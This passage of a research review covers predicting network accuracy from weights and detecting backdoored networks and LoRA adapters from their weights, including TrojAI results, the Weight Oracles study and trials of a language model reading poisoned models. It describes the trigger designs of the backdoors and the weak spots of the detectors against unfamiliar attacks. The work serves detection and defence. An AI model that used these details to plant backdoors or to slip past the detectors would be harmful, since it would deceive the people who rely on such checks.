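The researchers then inspected the CIFAR-10 networks by hand and found that the range of the biases (the largest minus the smallest) in the first and last layers often correlated with accuracy. Every bias started at zero, so the range reflects how far training moved them. When the researchers plotted the first layer's range against the last layer's, the networks trained with plain gradient descent mostly lay along a line. These networks did worse than those trained with Adam or RMSprop. The Adam and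 RMSprop networks formed two groups, one with high accuracy and one near chance. The networks near chance were exactly those whose largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1.

The researchers offer these patterns only as a source of hypotheses. One hypothesis is that the threshold works because CIFAR-10's classes are equally common. If the hidden layers pass on no useful information, the last layer can do no better than give every class the same score, so nothing pushes apart biases that start at zero. On SVHN, a failed network should instead learn a large bias for the most common digit, and the rule should stop working. The zoo is public, so this would be easy to check. Either way, the clearest rule from the search identifies failed runs but doesn't help rank the successful ones.

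### Altering the weights

Shuffling the weights within each layer, and likewise the biases, ruins most networks that have learned anything, as it did the CIFAR-10 network that Ahmed shuffled. But the layer statistics stay the same, so a meta-model that predicts accuracy from them gives the same prediction as before. Even the predictions of the meta-model trained on raw weights changed by only 1.3 percentage points on average when Unterthiner and colleagues shuffled the three convolutional layers of 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks in this way. Shuffling the last layer changed them by 5.9 points.

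Rescaling does the opposite of shuffling, changing the statistics but preserving the function. Tran and colleagues rescaled hidden units in the zoo's ReLU networks by random factors of up to 10,000. For predictions from layer statistics, τ fell from 0.915 to 0.516, while for their own meta-model, which accounts for this symmetry, it went from 0.926 to 0.924. Training doesn't produce rescalings this extreme, so the fall matters little for ordinary networks. But together with the shuffling result, it shows that the statistics predict accuracy only because training makes them correlate with it.

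The 2020 paper also tested the effect of multiplying all the weights by the same positive number c. It says this never changes a ReLU network's accuracy, which is true if the biases are zero but false in general. Suppose a hidden unit outputs 1 for some image. Class A's score is that output times a weight of 1, and class B's score is just a bias of 1.5, so the network answers B. If every weight and bias is doubled, the hidden unit outputs 2, class A scores 2 × 2 = 4 and class B scores 3, so the answer changes to A. To keep the answers the same, the biases would have to be multiplied by c in the first layer, c² in the second, c³ in the third and so on.

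The meta-model's predictions moved by 4 to 5 points when the scaling factor c was 2, 10 or 100, but by 11 to 14 points when it was 0.1 or 0.001. The paper takes this to mean that the meta-model has learned to ignore enlargement but not shrinkage. However, shrinking a network reduces the signals passing through it faster than it reduces the last layer's biases. With enough shrinkage, the biases alone determine the output, so the network gives nearly every image the same answer and its accuracy drops to chance. The large changes in the predictions may well be correct.

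### Transfer to other networks

Unterthiner and colleagues were mainly interested in patterns that hold across datasets, so they applied each meta-model, unchanged, to networks trained on the other three datasets. The predicted accuracies were often far off, because some datasets are much harder than others, but the rankings were still mostly correct. With layer statistics as input, τ ranged from 0.60 (trained on SVHN networks, tested on MNIST networks) to 0.80 (trained on MNIST, tested on CIFAR-10), which means the meta-models put 80% to 90% of network pairs in the right order.

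The transfer between datasets is real, but it may not require much knowledge of what makes a network good. The lower of these scores are not far above what a predictor could achieve just by recognising failed networks, which probably look alike whatever the dataset. The settings also came from the same ranges for each dataset, so settings that worked on one would often work on another.

A harder test used 216 residual networks, or ResNets, which are much deeper and have extra connections that skip layers. They were trained on the colour version of CIFAR-10, and the best reached 93% accuracy. Because their architecture is different, the meta-model could use only the 14 statistics of the last layer. For comparison, the researchers also ranked the networks by their accuracy on the training images.

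| ResNet width | τ from weights | Pairs in order | τ from training accuracy | Pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.28 | 64% | 0.83 | 92% |
| ×2 | 0.59 | 80% | 0.77 | 89% |
| ×4 | 0.32 | 66% | 0.64 | 82% |

The weights carry some information here, but running the network on the training images, when they are available, works much better. The meta-model's ranking also agreed slightly better with training accuracy than with test accuracy (0.50 against 0.32 for the widest networks). It could not have learned the difference from the Small CNN Zoo, whose networks are too small to overfit, so their training and test accuracies are almost equal.

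Even for simple networks, a meta-model's predictions seem to get worse as the architecture differs more from the one it was trained on. In a supplementary experiment on fully connected networks, a meta-model trained on CIFAR-10 networks with 8 units per hidden layer scored 0.757 on networks with 16 units, 0.651 with 32 and 0.555 with 64.

Besides the hope of learning about training, the paper gives two practical reasons for predicting accuracy from weights. A prediction takes less computation than a test, and it could help to stop unsuccessful training runs early. Testing on images can't fully replace prediction for early stopping, because a test measures only the network's current accuracy. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) addresses this use with meta-models that predict a network's future or final accuracy during training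 from its current weights and, optionally, its earlier ones.

### Scores in 2026

Researchers have since built many meta-models that respect the symmetries of weights, but layer statistics have remained a strong baseline. The table below gives τ for accuracy prediction. The first row comes from Tran and colleagues, and the others come from *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026). *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* introduces new zoos of ResNets and vision transformers (transformers that classify images), along with a meta-model that starts from a graph of individual units and merges them into layers and larger blocks.

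| Base networks | Weights per network | Layer statistics | Ordinary graph meta-model | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN Zoo, ReLU networks | 4,970 | 0.915 | 0.897 | 0.926 |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 0.837 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| Vision transformers, one architecture | 21 million | 0.877 | 0.804 | 0.940 |
| Vision transformers, unseen architectures | 2–48 million | 0.795 | 0.577 | 0.863 |

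On the original zoo, the best meta-model orders only about half a percentage point more pairs of networks correctly than layer statistics. The gap is wider for larger networks, and wider still when there are few training examples. With a tenth of the ResNet-18 training data, layer statistics scored 0.677 and the best meta-model 0.860. Layer statistics do better at predicting errors on blurred or otherwise corrupted images, where they came first on ResNet-18 with the same small training set (0.847 against 0.839 for the best hierarchical version).

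The ordinary graph meta-model did worse than layer statistics on both groups of transformers. Dayan and colleagues cite a proof that graph meta-models can express the 2020 statistics method, so the problem is probably the computing resources they need. On the transformers with 21 million weights, a second layer of message passing did not fit in the memory of a 64-gigabyte graphics processor.

Each training run in the new zoos contributes five snapshots, taken after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 passes through the data. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues keep all five in the same split, which prevents leakage, but a meta-model may still get part of its score from a shortcut, detecting how long a network has trained.

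The highest scores on the Small CNN Zoo come from methods that run the network. Sarangi and colleagues probe every layer and reach a τ of 0.965 on the CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 0.941 for the best method that uses only weights. The gap is larger on the CNN Wild Park, a collection of convolutional networks with varied architectures, at 0.940 against 0.885. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) points out that methods designed for one fixed architecture cannot be tested on the Wild Park.

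Kozyra and Bronstein tested transfer more strictly on their 1,200 vision transformers. Their meta-model predicts a network's loss (a measure of error that also takes confidence into account) instead of its accuracy. They compute τ only over pairs of networks with the same architecture, so a meta-model can't score well just by learning that larger networks usually do better. On unseen architectures of familiar size, their meta-model scored 0.797, compared with 0.546 for the best alternative. On architectures larger than any in its training set, the scores were 0.754 and 0.580. Each figure comes from a single training run of the meta-model.

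Even here, the meta-model may be detecting the recipe. Kozyra and Bronstein trained every architecture with the same 12 recipes, which combine four amounts of training data with three learning rates. If more data always gave a lower loss, a meta-model that detected only the amount of data would order 54 of the 66 pairs of recipes correctly and the other 12 at random, for a τ of 0.82, slightly above the best score. Real losses won't follow the amount of data this closely, but a baseline that predicts the loss from the recipe alone, like Unterthiner and colleagues' comparison with hyperparameters, would show how much the weights add.

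## Detecting hidden behaviour and describing what a network does

Testing a network shows how it behaves only on the inputs someone thought to try. That is usually enough to estimate accuracy, but it can miss a backdoor. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when a message began with "Your SEP code is" followed by the right three digits. A tester who knew the phrase could find the digits in at most 1,000 tries, but hardly anyone would type the phrase by accident. The weights must store the hidden behaviour whether or not anyone triggers it, so a meta-model that reads them might find it without knowing the trigger.

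### Trained detectors and unfamiliar attacks

Most detectors are meta-classifiers that learn from examples of clean and backdoored networks. *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco et al., 2023) trained one on about 4,000 image classifiers. The meta-classifier was over 99% accurate when the test and training networks had the same types of trigger.

A linear classifier can also do well. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a method entered in the competitions of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors (which it calls Trojans). For each architecture, the method subtracts the weights of a common ancestor, rescales each block of weights, and keeps the 1,000 weights that best separate clean from backdoored networks. A linear classifier on those weights had an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00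 in five competition rounds. In a sixth round, where the test networks had different triggers from the training networks and came from a different distribution, its AUROC was 0.52, about chance. The only entry above 0.8 in that round used trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor.

It isn't clear what the linear classifier detects. In one round, the average weight sizes of backdoored and clean networks overlapped too much to tell the two groups apart, although backdoored networks might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier given the size of each block of weights separately was 64% accurate, so the sizes contain some information about backdoors. Huster and colleagues say they have no strong explanation for this.

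Permutation symmetry also matters for detection. When every network had its own random initialisation, the classifier often failed on raw weights. Sorting the values within each block, which gives a very detailed form of layer statistics, raised AUROC from 0.71 to 1.00 for one set of CIFAR-10 networks and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a set of vision transformers. Sorting also helped classifiers detect a trigger they weren't trained on. Classifiers trained on Fashion-MNIST networks with one of two triggers scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on networks with the other.

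*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller networks when a reference set is available, but gets much worse on large ones. Trigger inversion takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the networks grew. The report also describes "natural" Trojans, weaknesses that arise without an attacker when a network learns a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Networks labelled clean can therefore have some of the same weaknesses as backdoored ones.

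More recent detectors examine LoRA adapters, which many people download from public repositories. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarise each adapter in 20 numbers. Most are based on singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along each of its main directions. The idea is that a simple link from trigger to response should concentrate the adapter's changes in a few directions. For each of three model families, they trained a linear classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each classifier then classified 50 clean and 50 backdoored test adapters correctly. The backdoored test adapters had the same two types of trigger as the backdoored training adapters.

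In one family, the researchers also checked which words the adapter's strongest direction promoted. For the most heavily poisoned adapters, a form of the backdoor's output, "hacked", ranked about fifth on average. It was absent from the top 20 for clean adapters, and usually for the most lightly poisoned ones too. Listing the promoted words comes closer to describing the behaviour than a label does, although the researchers already knew which word to look for.

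In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on three types of attack on language models that classify news, then tested them on a fourth. Their detector, which computes singular-value statistics separately for each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer), had a mean AUROC of 0.943. PEFTGuard, a convolutional meta-classifier that reads the raw adapter weights, scored 0.840 after 24 hours of training.

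A five-number version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector scored only 0.468 on unfamiliar attacks. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole reason, because this version scored between 0.41 and 0.64 on three of the four attack types even after training on the same type. The perfect scores came from other adapters and used 20 numbers instead of five, and either difference could explain the gap.

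Z-PEFT's own results vary widely with what is missing from the training data.

| Missing from Z-PEFT's training data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (new adapters of familiar types) | 0.999 |
| One of the four attacks on news classifiers | 0.910–0.989 |
| The "Alpaca" attack | 0.635 |
| All adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA | 0.263 |

A score of 0.263 means the detector usually rated clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Reversing its ratings would give 0.737, but someone who meets a new kind of adapter has no way of knowing to reverse them. Neither of these studies tested its detector against attackers who knew how it worked.

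### Weight Oracles

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, tried to avoid the need for backdoored examples. They trained Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights, to read tiny transformers that classify four-token sequences into ten classes. Each transformer has about 2,000 weights, not counting the table that turns its 1,000 possible tokens into numbers. Qwen never receives that table. A learned layer converts each row of a weight matrix into a form that Qwen can process like a word, and a marker identifies the matrix the row came from.

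The first task was to simulate the transformers. The language model learned to multiply a matrix by a vector quite suddenly: its accuracy stayed near 10%, or chance, for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%. But when it had to simulate a whole feed-forward block in one go, it got stuck at 45%. The block computes

output = h + MLP(h)

where h is the block's input and MLP(h) is a correction that depends on the weights. Kabra and colleagues found that a classifier that uses h alone, without any of the block's weights, gets 45.1%. The language model had apparently learned to copy the input and ignore the weights. Anyone who saw only the 45%, well above chance, might have concluded that it was partly reading the network.

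Kabra and colleagues then split the simulation into steps. The language model made five passes, each multiplying one weight matrix by a vector, while ordinary code did everything else, including computing the nonlinear functions and passing results from step to step. These simulations were 99.0% accurate on new transformers. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that code could easily have done the multiplications too. The result shows that a language model can learn to use weights in this form, but the code specified how the steps fit together.

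For the second task, detection, the researchers trained the language model on about 4,400 transformers, none of them backdoored. Many had harmless anomalies, such as dead units, added noise or unusually large attention weights. One kind of anomaly closely resembled a backdoor, in that a particular token pushed the output towards a particular class wherever it appeared. The language model learned to give short answers to 17 fixed questions, for example by describing the weights in one part of the attention layer as "large" or "normal". To score a new transformer, the researchers combined the language model's answers to 13 of the questions.

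The oracle's AUROC was 0.93 on transformers with a trigger in the first position and 0.81 on a mixture of four backdoor types. The table compares the oracle with two simple statistics on each type.

| Backdoor type | Overall size of the weights | Attention statistic | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Disguised | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
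| Faint | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The attention statistic does well on the first two types and fails on the others, while the oracle never drops below 0.74. If the mixture contained 50 backdoored transformers, like the main test set, each row is based on only about a dozen, so small differences mean little. It is also unclear which method is better at detecting first-position triggers, because the statistic scores higher in the table, but elsewhere the paper reports only 0.752 for it against the oracle's 0.93 and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

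Learning to simulate transformers didn't make the language model a better detector overall. When Kabra and colleagues started the detection training from the simulator, AUROC on the mixture fell from 0.81 to 0.73. It rose to 0.974 for first-position triggers but fell to 0.496 for faint ones. Most of the detection questions are about sizes and proportions in the weights, and can be answered without working out what the network computes. Kabra and colleagues accordingly say that the oracle detects statistical correlates of backdoors rather than the mechanism. They don't test whether a small meta-model trained on the same harmless anomalies would do as well.

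Testing is still a practical alternative for networks this small, because every trigger was a single token and a tester could try all 1,000 tokens in each of the four positions. The oracle would be more useful for large networks, but feeding it every weight becomes impractical beyond a few million weights.

### How many alarms would be right

At one setting, the oracle flagged 94% of the transformers with a first-position trigger and 20% of the clean ones. Half of the test transformers were backdoored, but in a public repository the share would probably be far lower. Suppose 1 in 100 is backdoored and we scan 10,000 networks. The oracle flags 94 of the 100 backdoored networks and 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones, so the share of flags that are right is

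94 / (94 + 1,980) ≈ 4.5%

A flag is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. The absence of a flag is more informative, because only 6 of the 7,926 unflagged networks (about 0.08%) are backdoored. The oracle could therefore help decide which networks to test more thoroughly, if attackers use only the type of backdoor it detects best. For half of the flagged networks to be backdoored, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to just under 1%.

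Small test sets can't establish a false alarm rate that low. The LoRA detector with perfect scores raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters per model family, but a detector with a true false alarm rate of 6% would get the same result about one time in 20. At that rate, even if it caught every backdoor, only about 14% of the adapters it flagged would have one.

### Describing fine-tuning in words

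Goel and colleagues' method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, describes a model's hidden behaviour in words instead of only flagging it. They add a LoRA adapter to a fine-tuned model and ask the combined model, "What topic were you trained on?" They made 4,660 fine-tuned models, each with its own hidden topic, and trained a single adapter across them until the combined models named their topics.

They then tested the adapter on 100 models with new topics. Another language model graded the answers on a five-point scale, and the average grade was 4.76. Asking the same question without the adapter gave 1.21, and guessing the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions gave 1.38. When the trigger was an invisible character, which never appeared in the adapter's training, the average was 4.66 with the character at the start of a message and 4.58 with it at a random position.

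These answers describe behaviour that ordinary testing missed, and they aren't limited to a fixed list of categories. But they give only the topic, not the trigger. Every test model had a hidden topic, so the grades don't show how the adapter would answer for a model without one. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained another adapter to recover the headline behind a set of news stories used for fine-tuning. It did well, but an adapter trained for one task was essentially useless for the other.

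The method runs the modified model on a question instead of reading the weights as a list of numbers. This makes it more like probing than like the detectors above, except that the adapter also changes how the model processes the question.

### General-purpose language models as readers

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of networks that play simple video games. Without tools, Astra could tell which game each network played. For one network with 17,253 weights, it answered "Breakout" with 99% confidence.

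In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra was right in all 12 trials, three on each of four networks, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. So it does read the weights, but the first layer of these networks reveals a lot, because it is almost a map of where objects appeared during training. Each input stands for one kind of object in one cell of a 10 × 10 grid, and the prompt labels the kinds, for example as "agent" or "obstacles". If an object never appears in a cell during training, the weights from the matching input stay close to their small starting values. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) drew these maps with three lines of code, and a person can recognise Breakout from the row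 of large weights where the paddle moves.

To test whether Astra could work out more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that weren't in the original experiment. In one, moles pop up in nine holes and the player hits them by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found all nine holes and named Whac-A-Mole in all three runs, but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another, the player is a falling asteroid that dodges bullets from the spaceship it is trying to hit. Astra worked out that the player moves down past moving hazards to a moving target, but called the game Frogger every time and never identified the ship as the source of the hazards. It did better in one run on the third game, where "up" and "down" fire shots. Since the player never left the middle row, Astra inferred that these actions do something other than move. As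 in Ahmed's study of image classifiers, coming up with a familiar name was easier than describing the details correctly.

Some networks can be described completely. Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write networks itself, and Goworek and colleagues gave two language models one of these, which plays Breakout. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Each translated it into a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. The programs also showed that two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. But Astra had designed the network as a set of rules, with only 815 of its 20,486 weights different from zero, and training does not produce networks this tidy.

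### Searching for a poisoned language model

Goworek and colleagues next gave Astra the weights of two small language models as text files and asked which was poisoned. The poisoned one produced gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword. Astra could open files but not run code.

| Task | Astra's correct choices |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
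| Adapter with a malicious personality or a harmless one | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor or a harmless one | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 (two reasoning settings) |

Coin flips would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time, and at least 23 of 32 about 1% of the time. Even the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because all ten runs compared the same two models, so any consistent habit of judgement would give either 10 of 10 or 0 of 10. Each time, Astra's reason was that several special tokens that rarely occur in normal text looked trained in one model and untouched in the other. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra usually concluded that the model had learned to stop writing too early, which was also wrong. Astra never found a trigger or described the malicious behaviour in any task.

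According to Maier's (2026) review of their experiments in *Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi and colleagues had a similar failure. Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too eager to agree with the user). It succeeded on all three pairs once it could see how the models' attention responded to texts it chose.

Tools also improved Astra's results in a study of medical networks. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients and planted a relationship for Astra to find, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6. Without tools, Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. In 12 of those runs, the calculator hid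 the weights and returned only the network's predictions, so access to the weights added nothing here. But this relationship was easier to find by testing than a backdoor might be, because the laboratory value was above 6 in about 40% of patients, whereas a backdoor's trigger might never occur in a test.

The weights were more useful when Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve a small Qwen language model at mathematics. Astra could run code on the weights and test the model on up to 50 inputs. It noticed that the model often got stuck repeating itself, traced the problem to one direction in the output of two layers, and removed that direction by editing 0.016% of the weights. The share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, and the score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Maier points out that the edit removed an obstacle without adding mathematical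 ability, and that the report doesn't compare it with simpler ways to stop the repetition. Still, the edit tested whether that direction caused the repetition, and none of the detectors' labels allow such a test of cause.

Goworek and colleagues think language models could help interpretability researchers even if they are no better than people at reading weights. Existing methods already produce more than anyone can inspect, including millions of candidate features from a single language model, and much of the inspection is repetitive. They also suggest testing interpretability methods on networks like Astra's Breakout player, since the language model can produce a description of each unit's purpose before anyone tries to work it out. Researchers would still have to show that methods that pass such a test also work on networks trained in the ordinary way.
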